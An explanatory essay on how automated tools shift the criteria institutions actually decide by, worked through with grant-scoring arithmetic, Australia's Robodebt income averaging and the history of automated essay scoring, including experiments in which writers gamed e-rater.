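# How automation and AI tools change the criteria institutions judge by

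## What it means for a decision criterion to change

Institutions make many of their decisions by judging cases against criteria. A welfare agency judges whether a person is in need, a research funder whether a proposal is original, and a court whether a defendant is likely to offend again. Each usually has a written standard that names what counts. Over the past half-century, these institutions have handed parts of the work to databases and scoring formulas, then to statistical risk scores, and now to large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can read, write and rate documents. Institutions adopted most of these tools to make judgment faster, cheaper or more consistent, and few meant to change the standard itself. But the standard can still change in practice if decisions come to depend on whatever the tool represents well. The people in charge may not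 notice, because the written standard has stayed the same.

Critics have raised this suspicion about Australian welfare debts, the marking of school essays, job interviews, grant terminations and scientific peer review. It also arises in AI research, where one model often grades the work of another. Checking it requires careful wording, because people who complain that "the standard has changed" can mean several things.

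### Stated and effective criteria

A criterion is a quality or fact that a decision should depend on, such as need, originality, or income in a given fortnight. The stated criteria are those written in a law, guideline, policy or rubric (a written list of points for scoring a piece of work). The effective criteria are those that actually determine the decisions. An investigator can't look these up in a document and has to infer them from many past decisions, by working out what separated the cases that succeeded from those that failed.

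Stated and effective criteria probably never match perfectly, with or without a machine. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) describes university committees that settle their hiring or admissions criteria in abstract discussion, for instance about what the department should be known for in five years. As members read the files, they notice that these criteria do not capture what excites them about individual candidates. Evaluating a tool therefore depends on whether practice changed when the tool was introduced, since a gap between rule and practice is not by itself evidence against it.

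Criterion drift is a change in an institution's effective criteria that follows the arrival of a tool, without a decision to change the stated criteria. The tool may not have caused the change. Staff, budgets and political pressure often change in the same months as the software, so whether the tool was the cause is a separate question in each case.

### A worked example

The simplest model of a judgment on several criteria is a weighted sum. Score each case on each criterion, multiply each score by a number called its weight, and add up the results:

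total = (weight of originality × originality score) + (weight of soundness × soundness score)

A weight is how much the decision changes when one feature of the case changes and the others stay the same. If originality has a weight of 0.5, one more point of originality adds half a point to the total. Most panels do not decide by formula, but the definition applies even to a panel that decides only by discussion. If a more original but otherwise identical proposal would have fared no better with that panel, originality had no weight in its decisions, even if it was listed in the guidelines.

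Suppose a funder has money for one of two applications. A is original but a little shaky, and B is solid but less new.

| Application | Originality | Soundness | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

With equal weights, A wins by 7.0 to 6.5. With weights of 0.2 for originality and 0.8 for soundness, B wins by 7.4 to 5.8, although neither application has changed and the guidelines still list the same two criteria. If w is the weight of originality, A's total is 5 + 4w and B's is 8 − 3w, so the two are equal when w is 3/7, or about 0.43. A fall in w from 0.50 to 0.42 is therefore enough for B to win the grant.

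The effective weights can change without anyone at the funder altering them. Suppose the guidelines fix the weights at 0.5 each, and the funder brings in a program to score originality. The program does this poorly and bunches the scores towards the middle, so A's 9 becomes 7 and B's 5 becomes 6. Soundness scores stay as they were. A now totals 6.0 and B totals 7.0. Because four points of real difference in originality have shrunk to one, each real point now moves the total by 0.125, while each point of soundness still moves it by 0.5. This has the same effect as weighting originality at 0.2 and soundness at 0.8, though an auditor who checked the sums against the guidelines would find no mistake.

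To find it, the auditor would need a reference judgment, which is a judgment of the same case by a qualified person who has not seen the tool's output. Here, the original 9 and 5 are the reference judgments. Without them, the two proposals, scored 7 and 6, look fairly similar.

### Three things that resemble drift

One reversed decision proves very little, because B could have overtaken A for other reasons.

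The tool may have uncovered new information. Suppose a literature search finds an earlier paper containing A's central idea, and every qualified reader agrees that A's originality is a 5 and not a 9. A's total falls to 5.0 and B wins, but originality counts for as much as it did before. The funder has better information about the same criterion. This is the usual defence of a new tool, and often a good one. It is hard to rule out from outcomes alone, since better information and changed weights can both produce new winners. A useful check is whether qualified people would accept the new scores if they had the same information. Researchers have also used an experiment with risk scores to separate better prediction from changed weighting.

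A threshold shift changes how strict decisions are, while the same features count in the same proportions. If the funder supports every application that scores above 6.0, both A and B get money. If it raises the threshold to 6.8, B gets nothing, though the ranking and the weights stay the same. B's complaint would be different from one about criterion drift, and it has a different remedy.

In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, an opinion piece on US agencies, Talbert (2026) describes a borderline case of a changed criterion. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk-assessment software could give, and one study that Talbert cites estimated that this cut releases by half. Outcomes became harsher, but nothing in this account indicates that any particular fact about a detainee began to count for more or less. Somebody at the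 agency also chose the change, though through a software setting instead of a new regulation. Talbert argues that such a setting may need the public notice and comment that a regulation would get, and this argument doesn't depend on calling the change drift.

The remaining possibility is ordinary error. A reviewer misreads a table and gives A a 3 for soundness, so A's total drops to 6.0 and B wins. Mistakes like this affect all sorts of applications and roughly cancel out over many cases. But if a program misreads tables, every applicant who puts evidence in tables loses marks, and the layout of a proposal gains a weight that nobody gave it. That can accurately be called either error or drift. It differs from ordinary error because the mistakes correlate with a feature of the cases. Statistical tests for changed weights can detect this correlation, but a review of single decisions usually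 can't.

### Four routes from a tool to a changed criterion

A tool changes an input's weight most directly by leaving the input out. If a grants database has no field for an applicant's reply to the reviewers, and officials decide from the database, the reply has a weight of zero.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried that information would be left out of consideration because it was hard to put into a computer. One of his examples is a dataset of some 8,000 earthquakes, enough to show the outlines of the tectonic plates. It held nothing from before about 1960 because the older records were too hard to enter, not because any seismologist had judged those earthquakes unimportant. His other example is the Information Bank, a searchable archive that the New York Times had running by the autumn of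 1972. By his account, it could include only material that came easily out of typesetting machines. Because of such cases, Weizenbaum calls the computer "an instrument for the destruction of history".

That was more a forecast than a finding. Columbia Journalism Review's *Actually, it's about Ethics, AI, and Journalism* (2019) describes more modest effects. Reporters did complain that they could not search for new jargon, slang or acronyms, even when they could see the words in the abstracts on screen, because the list of permitted search terms lacked them. But the Information Bank lost money in almost every year of its commercial life and closed in 1983, well before it could have determined what anyone counted as fact. The mechanism is still sound, because it requires only that people rely on the system and stop going to the paper files.

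Omissions of this kind also tend to last. In an earlier article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) pointed out that large systems are often patchworks whose original programmers have left by the time anyone uses them. Decisions then rest on "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly", and those rules become very hard to change because any substantial change may stop the system from working.

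A second route is to replace a criterion that is hard to measure with a proxy that is easier to measure. The funder's program might score originality by how far a proposal's wording departs from that of earlier ones. *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor, 1950) sets out a vocabulary from personnel psychology for what can go wrong with such a measure. In that field, a "criterion" is a measure of success in a job, such as a salesperson's monthly sales, that an employer uses to check a hiring test. The measure is deficient if it misses part of success, as sales figures do by leaving out the hours a good salesperson spends training colleagues. It is contaminated if it picks up something that isn't part of success, such as the luck of having a rich district.

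The wording measure is deficient because a new experiment described in ordinary words scores low, and contaminated because odd vocabulary scores high. These faults cause different kinds of drift. Deficiency takes weight away from a stated criterion, whereas contamination gives weight to something that was never a stated criterion. Judgments by a panel of tired human reviewers have both faults too. It is easy to show that a proxy is imperfect, but harder to show that it errs in a different direction from whatever it replaced.

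A tool can also make one factor more prominent to the person deciding without removing any information. The grants officer still has the whole file, but a soundness score now appears in large type at the top of the first page, while the case for the idea's originality is on page eleven. Any change in how much weight each factor gets happens in the officer's own judgment.

The Social Security Administration's eCAT, a program that US disability examiners must use for initial decisions, may work partly in this way. It leads examiners through a five-step legal test, screen by screen, and generates the official explanation of the result. The regulation that contains the five steps did not change. But according to Talbert, the software fixes the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they get at each stage, and it leaves reasoning that has no place in the program out of the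 explanation that a court later reviews. Leaving out reasoning is closer to an omitted input than to prominence, and real systems will often combine routes like this. Talbert does not compare decisions made with and without eCAT, so the example shows only that drift could occur.

Finally, a criterion can change because the people being judged adapt to the tool. Once applicants learn that unusual wording raises the originality score, they use more of it. The program still gives wording the same weight, but wording becomes a weaker sign of originality, so originality counts for less in the decisions.

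The essay *Changing Places* (Agre, 2001) gives a small, harmless example. Designers built a public display with a camera that tracked the heads of passers-by and used a glance at the screen as a proxy for interest in the topic shown. Users soon wanted clearer cues about which movements they could use to control the display. A head movement made to control a screen is no longer much of a sign of what someone likes to read. Agre argues that such proxies work well enough while little depends on them, but become a problem once the system's choices matter to the people involved.

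### Changing the activity to suit the record

Institutions often rearrange an activity so that a computer can follow it, rather than waiting for people to adapt. *Surveillance and capture* (Agre, 1994) contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one draws on secret police and Big Brother watching. Agre's alternative, the capture model, concerns activities that organisations have "systematically reorganized" so that computers can track them in real time.

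The 2001 essay breaks capture into five stages and illustrates most of them with a library. An analyst first reduces the work to elements such as patrons, books, checking out, returning and declaring a book missing. The analyst then writes a formal grammar of the action sequences the library permits. Next, the library imposes the grammar, for example with a theft detector and a guard at the door, so that no book leaves without being checked out. Bar codes and scanners then record each step. In the final stage, which Agre calls elaboration, the records accumulate and people find other uses for them, including marketing, surveillance and evaluating performance.

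A criterion is most at risk of changing when an institution elaborates it. Libraries keep checkout records to track books. If a city later uses those records to decide which branches to fund, it won't count a reader who spends every afternoon at a table and borrows nothing. The records weren't designed to measure how good a library is, but the city can use them that way without anyone having to argue that borrowing matters more than reading.

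Decision criteria can change in this way without computers. In the preface to his 1976 book, part of which the trade magazine *Computers and People* reprinted that year, Weizenbaum wrote that people had begun to remake the world in the computer's image long before electronic computers existed. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, gives a fuller account of this older history. Scott uses the term "legibility" for the simplification that lets officials count, tax and manage what they govern from a distance. The book opens with German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who measured a forest by its volume of saleable timber and then planted forests to fit that measure, with a single species in straight rows. The first crop did very well, but later ones did badly because the undergrowth, insects and soil life that the measure left out had been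 keeping the trees healthy.

Scott's forestry example adds to the four routes by showing that a record can be accurate because the world was changed to fit it. When a forest has been replanted to match the timber tables, checking the tables against the forest turns up no error. The same would be true for a funder whose applicants have all learned to write for its scoring program. The program's scores might agree quite well with a careful reading of the proposals now arriving, and the loss would be in the proposals that nobody writes any more. To find that loss, an investigator would need evidence from before the program was introduced, or from somewhere it never reached.

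### "Criteria drift" in the evaluation of language models

Researchers who study how people evaluate LLMs use a nearly identical phrase, "criteria drift," in a different sense. They mean that graders revise their own criteria as they see more outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduced the term in a study of nine developers using EvalGen, an assistant that turns a user's criteria into automatic checks and compares those checks with the user's own grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began with the rule that every entity the model extracted from a text had to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only most of them to be.

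Later work uses the term in the same sense. Castañeda and colleagues apply it to the hiring committees mentioned above, and *ValiAssist* (2026) uses it in describing a system for instructors who check LLM-written feedback on programming. In these settings, the person judging changes the criteria more or less knowingly, and often for the better, because people tend to find out what they want by looking at examples. In an institution, however, criterion drift means that the actual basis for decisions changes while the stated criteria stay the same, and others may notice the change before the officials involved do.

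The two phenomena can overlap. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar revisions among domain experts, lay users and LLMs, and asks how far these are real changes of criteria and how far they are responses to the particular outputs on the screen. Shankar and colleagues accept that the revised criteria are not independent of the model being evaluated. Changing the requirement from "all proper nouns" to "most" brought it closer to what the model was already producing. A developer working alone can call that learning. But if a company's rubric still required all proper nouns while its graders had quietly begun to accept most, the change would also be criterion drift in the institutional sense.

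## Australia's Robodebt: fortnightly income replaced by a yearly average

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the earnings people had declared to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and treated unexplained differences as debts. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the programme divided them evenly and treated the result as fortnightly income.

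The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, designed and ran the programme. It shared responsibility with the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy and legislation. The main account of what they did is the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), which Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered after a public inquiry. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprints the Commission's overview at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

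### The legal test and the data

Under the Social Security Act 1991, income counted in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it (quoted in National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). The purpose was to help people when they needed it. Someone who earned well in August and nothing in March could get the full benefit in March.

Employers reported to the tax office each person's total income for the financial year and a period of employment, which they could give as the whole year. Dividing the total by 26 gives roughly the right fortnightly figure for someone with a steady full-time job, but few people with such jobs claim unemployment benefit. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the averaging for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that it suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

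### From a data match to a debt

According to the Commission's overview, the process went like this:

1. A computer compared the employer's total with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department sent the recipient a letter with instructions to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often all 26 fortnights.
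4. For each fortnight on benefit, the program checked the payment against the averaged income and counted any excess as an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the total, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty. It could deduct the money from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

In *Operation Myrtleford*'s account, the averaging came before the letter and was the reason for suspecting the recipient. In either account, the average counted as the person's income unless the person disproved it.

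The departments' main defence was that recipients had this chance to correct the figures, but for many it was a poor one. Some letters went to old addresses because the debts could be five years old or more. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Other recipients logged on and correctly confirmed the employer's total for the year, without being warned that the department would use their answer to calculate a debt.

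### A worked example

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a financial year. She loses her job and spends the other 13 on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit. She correctly declares no income while on benefit. Her employer reports the correct total of A$13,000, but lists her as employed for the whole year.

The programme first targeted the years 2010–11 to 2012–13. The Newstart income test of that period, which Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*, set out for the Parliamentary Library in 2013, ignored the first A$62 of income in a fortnight. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar between A$62 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Averaging gives the woman 13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 in every fortnight, so:

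reduction = 0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (500 − 250) = 94 + 150 = A$244

| Fortnights | Actual income | Averaged income | Correct reduction in benefit | Reduction after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13, in work | A$1,000 | A$500 | Not on benefit | Not on benefit |
| Last 13, on Newstart | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 | A$244 |

The apparent overpayment is 13 × 244 = A$3,172, or A$3,489.20 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. Under the later thresholds of A$104 and A$254, which YourLifeChoices lists for September 2017, the apparent debt would be only slightly smaller, with a reduction of A$222.60 a fortnight and a total of A$2,893.80 before any penalty.

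If a man earned A$500 in every fortnight of the same year, claimed Newstart for the last 13 and declared none of his income, the department really did overpay him by A$3,172. His yearly total is also A$13,000, so averaging gives both people the same debt. Moving A$1,000 from a fortnight in work to a fortnight on benefit changes what the law allows a person but not their yearly total, so the averaged calculation gave no weight to when in the year they earned it.

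The result also depends on which dates the woman's employer entered, which has nothing to do with her need. If the employer had entered the dates she actually worked, the program would have put A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, and no debt would have appeared. Averaged income, a proxy, had replaced actual fortnightly income as the criterion, and its accuracy varied with how carefully an employer had filled in a form.

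### What staff had checked before

Both the data match and the averaging predated Robodebt. Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years and used a discrepancy as a reason to open a file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

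Welfare agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, but as a fallback when a full investigation had failed to establish what the person earned in each fortnight. Often the recipient agreed that the average was about right. The commission found that the old practice had apparently led to few overestimates of income, and few if any complaints.

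Under Robodebt, the department skipped the investigation and went straight to the fallback, acting on the tax office's figure without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It designed the process to need as little staff time as possible, and deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some staff could not correct errors even when they saw them. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a January 2017 complaint from a Centrelink worker that officers were "not allowed to check" automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

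### How the averaging came to light

The department had early warning from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded from those results that about 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because they would be based on averages. The department did not properly evaluate the pilots before September 2016, when it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Karen Harfield, the manager in charge of customer compliance, told the Commission that she learned around that month that averaging was reaching more people than intended (The New Daily, 2022). By late January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

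Recipients and welfare groups identified the fault quickly. The Australian Council of Social Service explained it in a letter to the responsible minister in December 2016, when newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts. Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter that his first thought had been "they can't possibly have done that".

The official checks worked less well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information it had. In the woman's case that would be true in a narrow sense, since A$3,172 is the right amount if she earned A$500 every fortnight, but only her payslips would show that she did not. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, did see the problem and set debts aside because an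 average could not by itself prove what anyone had earned. The department complied in each case but kept averaging incomes for everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, few outsiders could see the pattern.

Two Federal Court cases finally forced the government to address whether it could use averaged income to establish debts. In the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In the second, Victoria Legal Aid, acting for Deanna Amato, argued that nobody had properly weighed the fortnightly income she had reported, or asked her employer for records that the government could have obtained. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income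 over exactly the period reported. The government then conceded, and on 27 November the court made orders by consent, as Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) describes. According to The Canberra Times, the orders set out how Centrelink had spread Amato's income for the 2012 financial year across 26 fortnights. The court declared that a decision-maker could not be satisfied that a debt existed on the basis of such an average.

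### Scale and settlements

Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court gives the latest official totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These figures measure debts without a legal basis, including some claimed from people who did owe money. The settlement has a separate category for people whose debts, when staff recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the sum the government had taken.

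In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It settled a class action in November that year, and the court approved a payment of about A$112 million in June 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants had lacked. With these, they could allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the programme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew it was likely to do harm. Two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement in 2024, and mediation in July 2025 produced a new settlement.

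Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily (2026), which puts the programme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Eligible claimants can ask for an individual assessment or take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on whether they lost money to an unlawful debt. A new category covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed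 payments in mid-2028.

### Savings, legal advice and the available data

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its explanation focuses more on people than on databases. It described a "powerful drive for savings", ministers with strong public positions and intense pressure on public servants. The budget package that contained Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, had announced in January 2015 that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". If this explanation is right, a department under such pressure might have found a way to raise more debts whatever data it had.

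The handling of legal advice supports that view. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed.

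The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, and referred no one for prosecution.

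The tax office's yearly figures alone cannot have caused the mass false debts. The figures had been available for years under the same Act, and they had not led to such debts while staff were still calling employers.

But internal emails suggest that the data shaped the plan from the start. In April 2014, eight months before Morrison became minister, a compliance director named Jason Ryman asked colleagues why the department needed further verification before acting on "trusted third party data". Ryman singled out the tax file, with its tens of thousands of high-risk cases, and noted that using it would mean "smoothing income over an extended period". According to a later email, the department received matches for 260,000 people for 2013–14 and could review about 30,000. Withnell thought that clearing the backlog might save close to A$1 billion over four years. The emails show officials starting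 from yearly records and asking what they could do with them, though the government had already campaigned on cutting debt, so budget pressure may also have shaped the plan.

Not everyone involved thought they were ignoring the law. Ryman wrote in a June 2014 minute that the legislation was "not a barrier" to averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it. In July, the department's lawyers were worried about accuracy and suggested telling people about a "possible debt" without giving a figure. Ryman replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

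I think the savings drive and the treatment of legal advice were the main causes of the false debts, because either more money for checking or a proper response to the lawyers could have prevented them even with the same data.

The yearly data explain only why the timing of income was lost. With fortnightly pay records, the same pressure could have produced just as many letters, but there would have been no need to average income.

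People inside the department also knew about the change. In November 2014 Jan Bailey, a manager at Human Services, wrote that the measure depended on changing the policy, with "an option to annualise income" replacing the existing calculation. Parliament never changed the Act in this way. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 stated that the new approach would not alter how the department assessed income.

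## Automated essay scoring: measurable features of text in place of argument

Automated essay scoring replaces a reader's opinion with counts of features in the text, such as words, commas and spelling errors. Its developers have been open about this since the 1960s, and they have tested the consequences far more carefully than Australia's welfare department tested Robodebt, which used averaged income in place of actual income.

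Ellis Page, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. His 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguished "trins" from "proxes". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates the trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

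In the first trial, at least four teachers judged the overall quality of each of 272 high-school essays. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of the text, or proxes. Page then calculated the correlation between each prox and the teachers' marks, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.51 for average word length, 0.34 for the number of commas and 0.32 for essay length. A weighted combination of all 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71.

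Page also used weights fitted to 138 essays to mark 138 others, which four people marked too. The correlations between pairs of these five judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page challenged readers to identify the computer. But Page acknowledged that the programs "largely ignored order and sequence", so shuffling an essay's sentences would ruin its argument without changing a measure such as the number of commas.

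### How e-rater produces a score

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for admission to US graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that works in three steps:

1. The program extracts ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The others are organisation, development, vocabulary level, average word length, and two comparisons of the essay's words with those in earlier essays on the same question.
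2. Developers give each feature a weight. They usually fit the weights to essays that people have already marked, by a statistical method (regression) that brings the predicted marks as close as possible to the human ones. Experts can also set the weights by hand.
3. For a new essay, the program works out how far each feature is above or below average, multiplies by the weights and adds up the results. It then rescales the total so that machine marks have the same average and spread as human marks.

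In symbols, with z for a feature's distance from the average and w for its weight:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

To score "organisation", the program labels stretches of text as introduction, thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion, using patterns learned from essays that people had labelled. It then compares the result with a minimal five-paragraph essay. "Development" is the average length of the labelled stretches. No feature measures whether the supporting ideas support the argument. Organisation and development generally got the largest weights, while the two vocabulary comparisons, the only features tied to the specific essay question, together got about 15 per cent of the weight.

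Length can also affect measures designed to exclude it. Attali and Burstein divide the number of errors by the number of words, but first add one to the error count to avoid zeros. An error-free essay of 200 words therefore has an error rate of 1/200, while an error-free essay of 400 words has a rate of 1/400.

### Agreement with human marks

The usual evidence for such programs is that they agree with human raters about as often as human raters agree with each other. In April 2012 Mark Shermis, an education dean at the University of Akron, presented a comparison of the two. In its press release, the university described the results as "virtually identical levels of accuracy". Les Perelman (2024), a retired MIT professor and a well-known critic of machine scoring, recounts and disputes the claim.

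Agreement with human raters does not by itself show that a scoring program is valid. Attali and Burstein, who worked at ETS, point out that a program that scored essays by length alone would clearly be "not valid," even though it would agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other.

Suppose a teacher marks five essays, A to E, on a scale of 1 to 6, and a developer fits a straight line to predict the mark from the essay's length. The best fit is mark = 0.6 + 0.007 × words.

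| Essay | Words | Teacher's mark | Formula | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| C | 400 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| D | 500 | 4 | 4.1 | 4 |
| E | 600 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| A, pasted in three times | 600 | 2 | 4.8 | 5 |

On the five ordinary essays, the formula matches the teacher every time, with a correlation of 0.97. It works because pupils with more to say tend to write more. The pasted essay has no more content than A, so the teacher still gives it at most a 2, but the formula gives it a 5. The formula would give only a 3 to a sixth pupil who made a brilliant case in 300 words.

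The formula gives argument a weight of zero. Comparing its scores with a teacher's on ordinary essays can't reveal this, because longer essays also tend to be better argued. Even if one essay in every hundred were padded, the formula could still match the teacher on the other 99.

A better check compares test marks with other evidence of how well people write. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports an ETS study that did this with about 1,700 prospective graduate students. Trained raters marked samples of the students' coursework. A single human rater's marks for the test essays correlated with the coursework marks at 0.31, and e-rater's at 0.24. The correlations with the grades professors had given the same coursework were almost equal, at 0.13 for the human rater and 0.12 for e-rater. E-rater's marks therefore reflected some real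 writing skill, though by the first measure less than a human rater's did.

Attali and Burstein preferred to compare two essays by the same student. Among almost 2,000 school pupils, e-rater's marks for the two essays had a correlation of 0.59, against 0.58 for the average of two human raters. They count this in the program's favour. Consistency is useful, but students' writing habits are consistent too. In Page's data, the lengths of two essays written by the same student about a month apart had a correlation of 0.55, so a formula based on length would also look fairly reliable.

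### Attempts to fool the program

Separating the effect of measurable features from that of writing quality requires essays in which the two don't match. ETS commissioned such essays before it used the e-rater scoring program on the GRE. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to trick the program into giving marks that were too high or too low. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater, including the cue words it detected, and wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was attempting, marked every essay on the GRE's six-point scale.

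Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, eight of them by at least two points above the readers' average. Writers had less success at getting scores that were too low, managing it with 10 of 24 essays. The most effective trick, shown in the table above, was repeating the same paragraphs several times. Rewording the first sentence of each repeated paragraph also worked well. Other essays got inflated marks despite faulty logic or rambling, provided they used relevant words and complex sentences.

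E-rater scored within a point of human raters 93 per cent of the time on the ordinary essays in the coursework study, but about 65 per cent of the time on the trick essays. The two readers still came within a point of each other on 92 per cent of the trick essays.

These writers were experts with a manual, so the results show how e-rater fails under attack but are little evidence of how often students attack it. Pupils can also find the weak points without a manual. *Essay Grading Goes Digital* (Manzo, 2017) describes a class of 12- and 13-year-olds in Irvine, California, who soon learned that a web-based grading program rewarded certain predictable words and phrases. They called this "schmoozing". In Virginia, a student, Zachary VanDerwerker, tested his school's new ETS scoring system with an essay that opened by repeating "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked". According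 to FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, the essay got a four, the top mark.

Perelman automated the attack with the BABEL Generator (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator), which produces grammatical gibberish in under two seconds. Engadget's *Essay generator can spew out BS, still get you an 'A'* (2014) reported that its essays could score 90 per cent or better on automated tests. Perelman says in *BABEL Generator* that the essays consistently got high marks from e-rater and from IntelliMetric, a rival program.

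ETS researchers responded with a filter to detect the generator's essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, found that they could flag these essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. They added that the generator was only one way to game a scorer, and that developers needed to measure a wider range of writing qualities. Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, replied that the filter "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could run the generator in an exam room. The generator was meant to show that a student could do well by putting the right proxies into any paper, however incoherent.

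I think Perelman is right about this. The filter catches nonsense from one source and leaves the weights for everything else unchanged. But nonsense essays can't show that ordinary candidates were getting the wrong marks, since very few candidates write nonsense.

### Differences between countries

Better evidence on that point comes from real GRE candidates. Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali of ETS published a comparison of human and machine marks in 2012, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise. It used about 3,000 essays discussing an issue and another 3,000 assessing somebody else's argument.

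For most countries, the differences between e-rater and human scores were trivial. But on the issue essays, candidates from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The difference was much smaller for candidates from Taiwan, who share a language with the mainland, so language alone did not seem to explain it. The study suggested that coaching schools on the mainland were encouraging candidates to memorise long passages of correct, all-purpose prose. Human raters had instructions to mark down off-topic text, which e-rater was less able to recognise. On the argument essays, African American candidates showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, averaging about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

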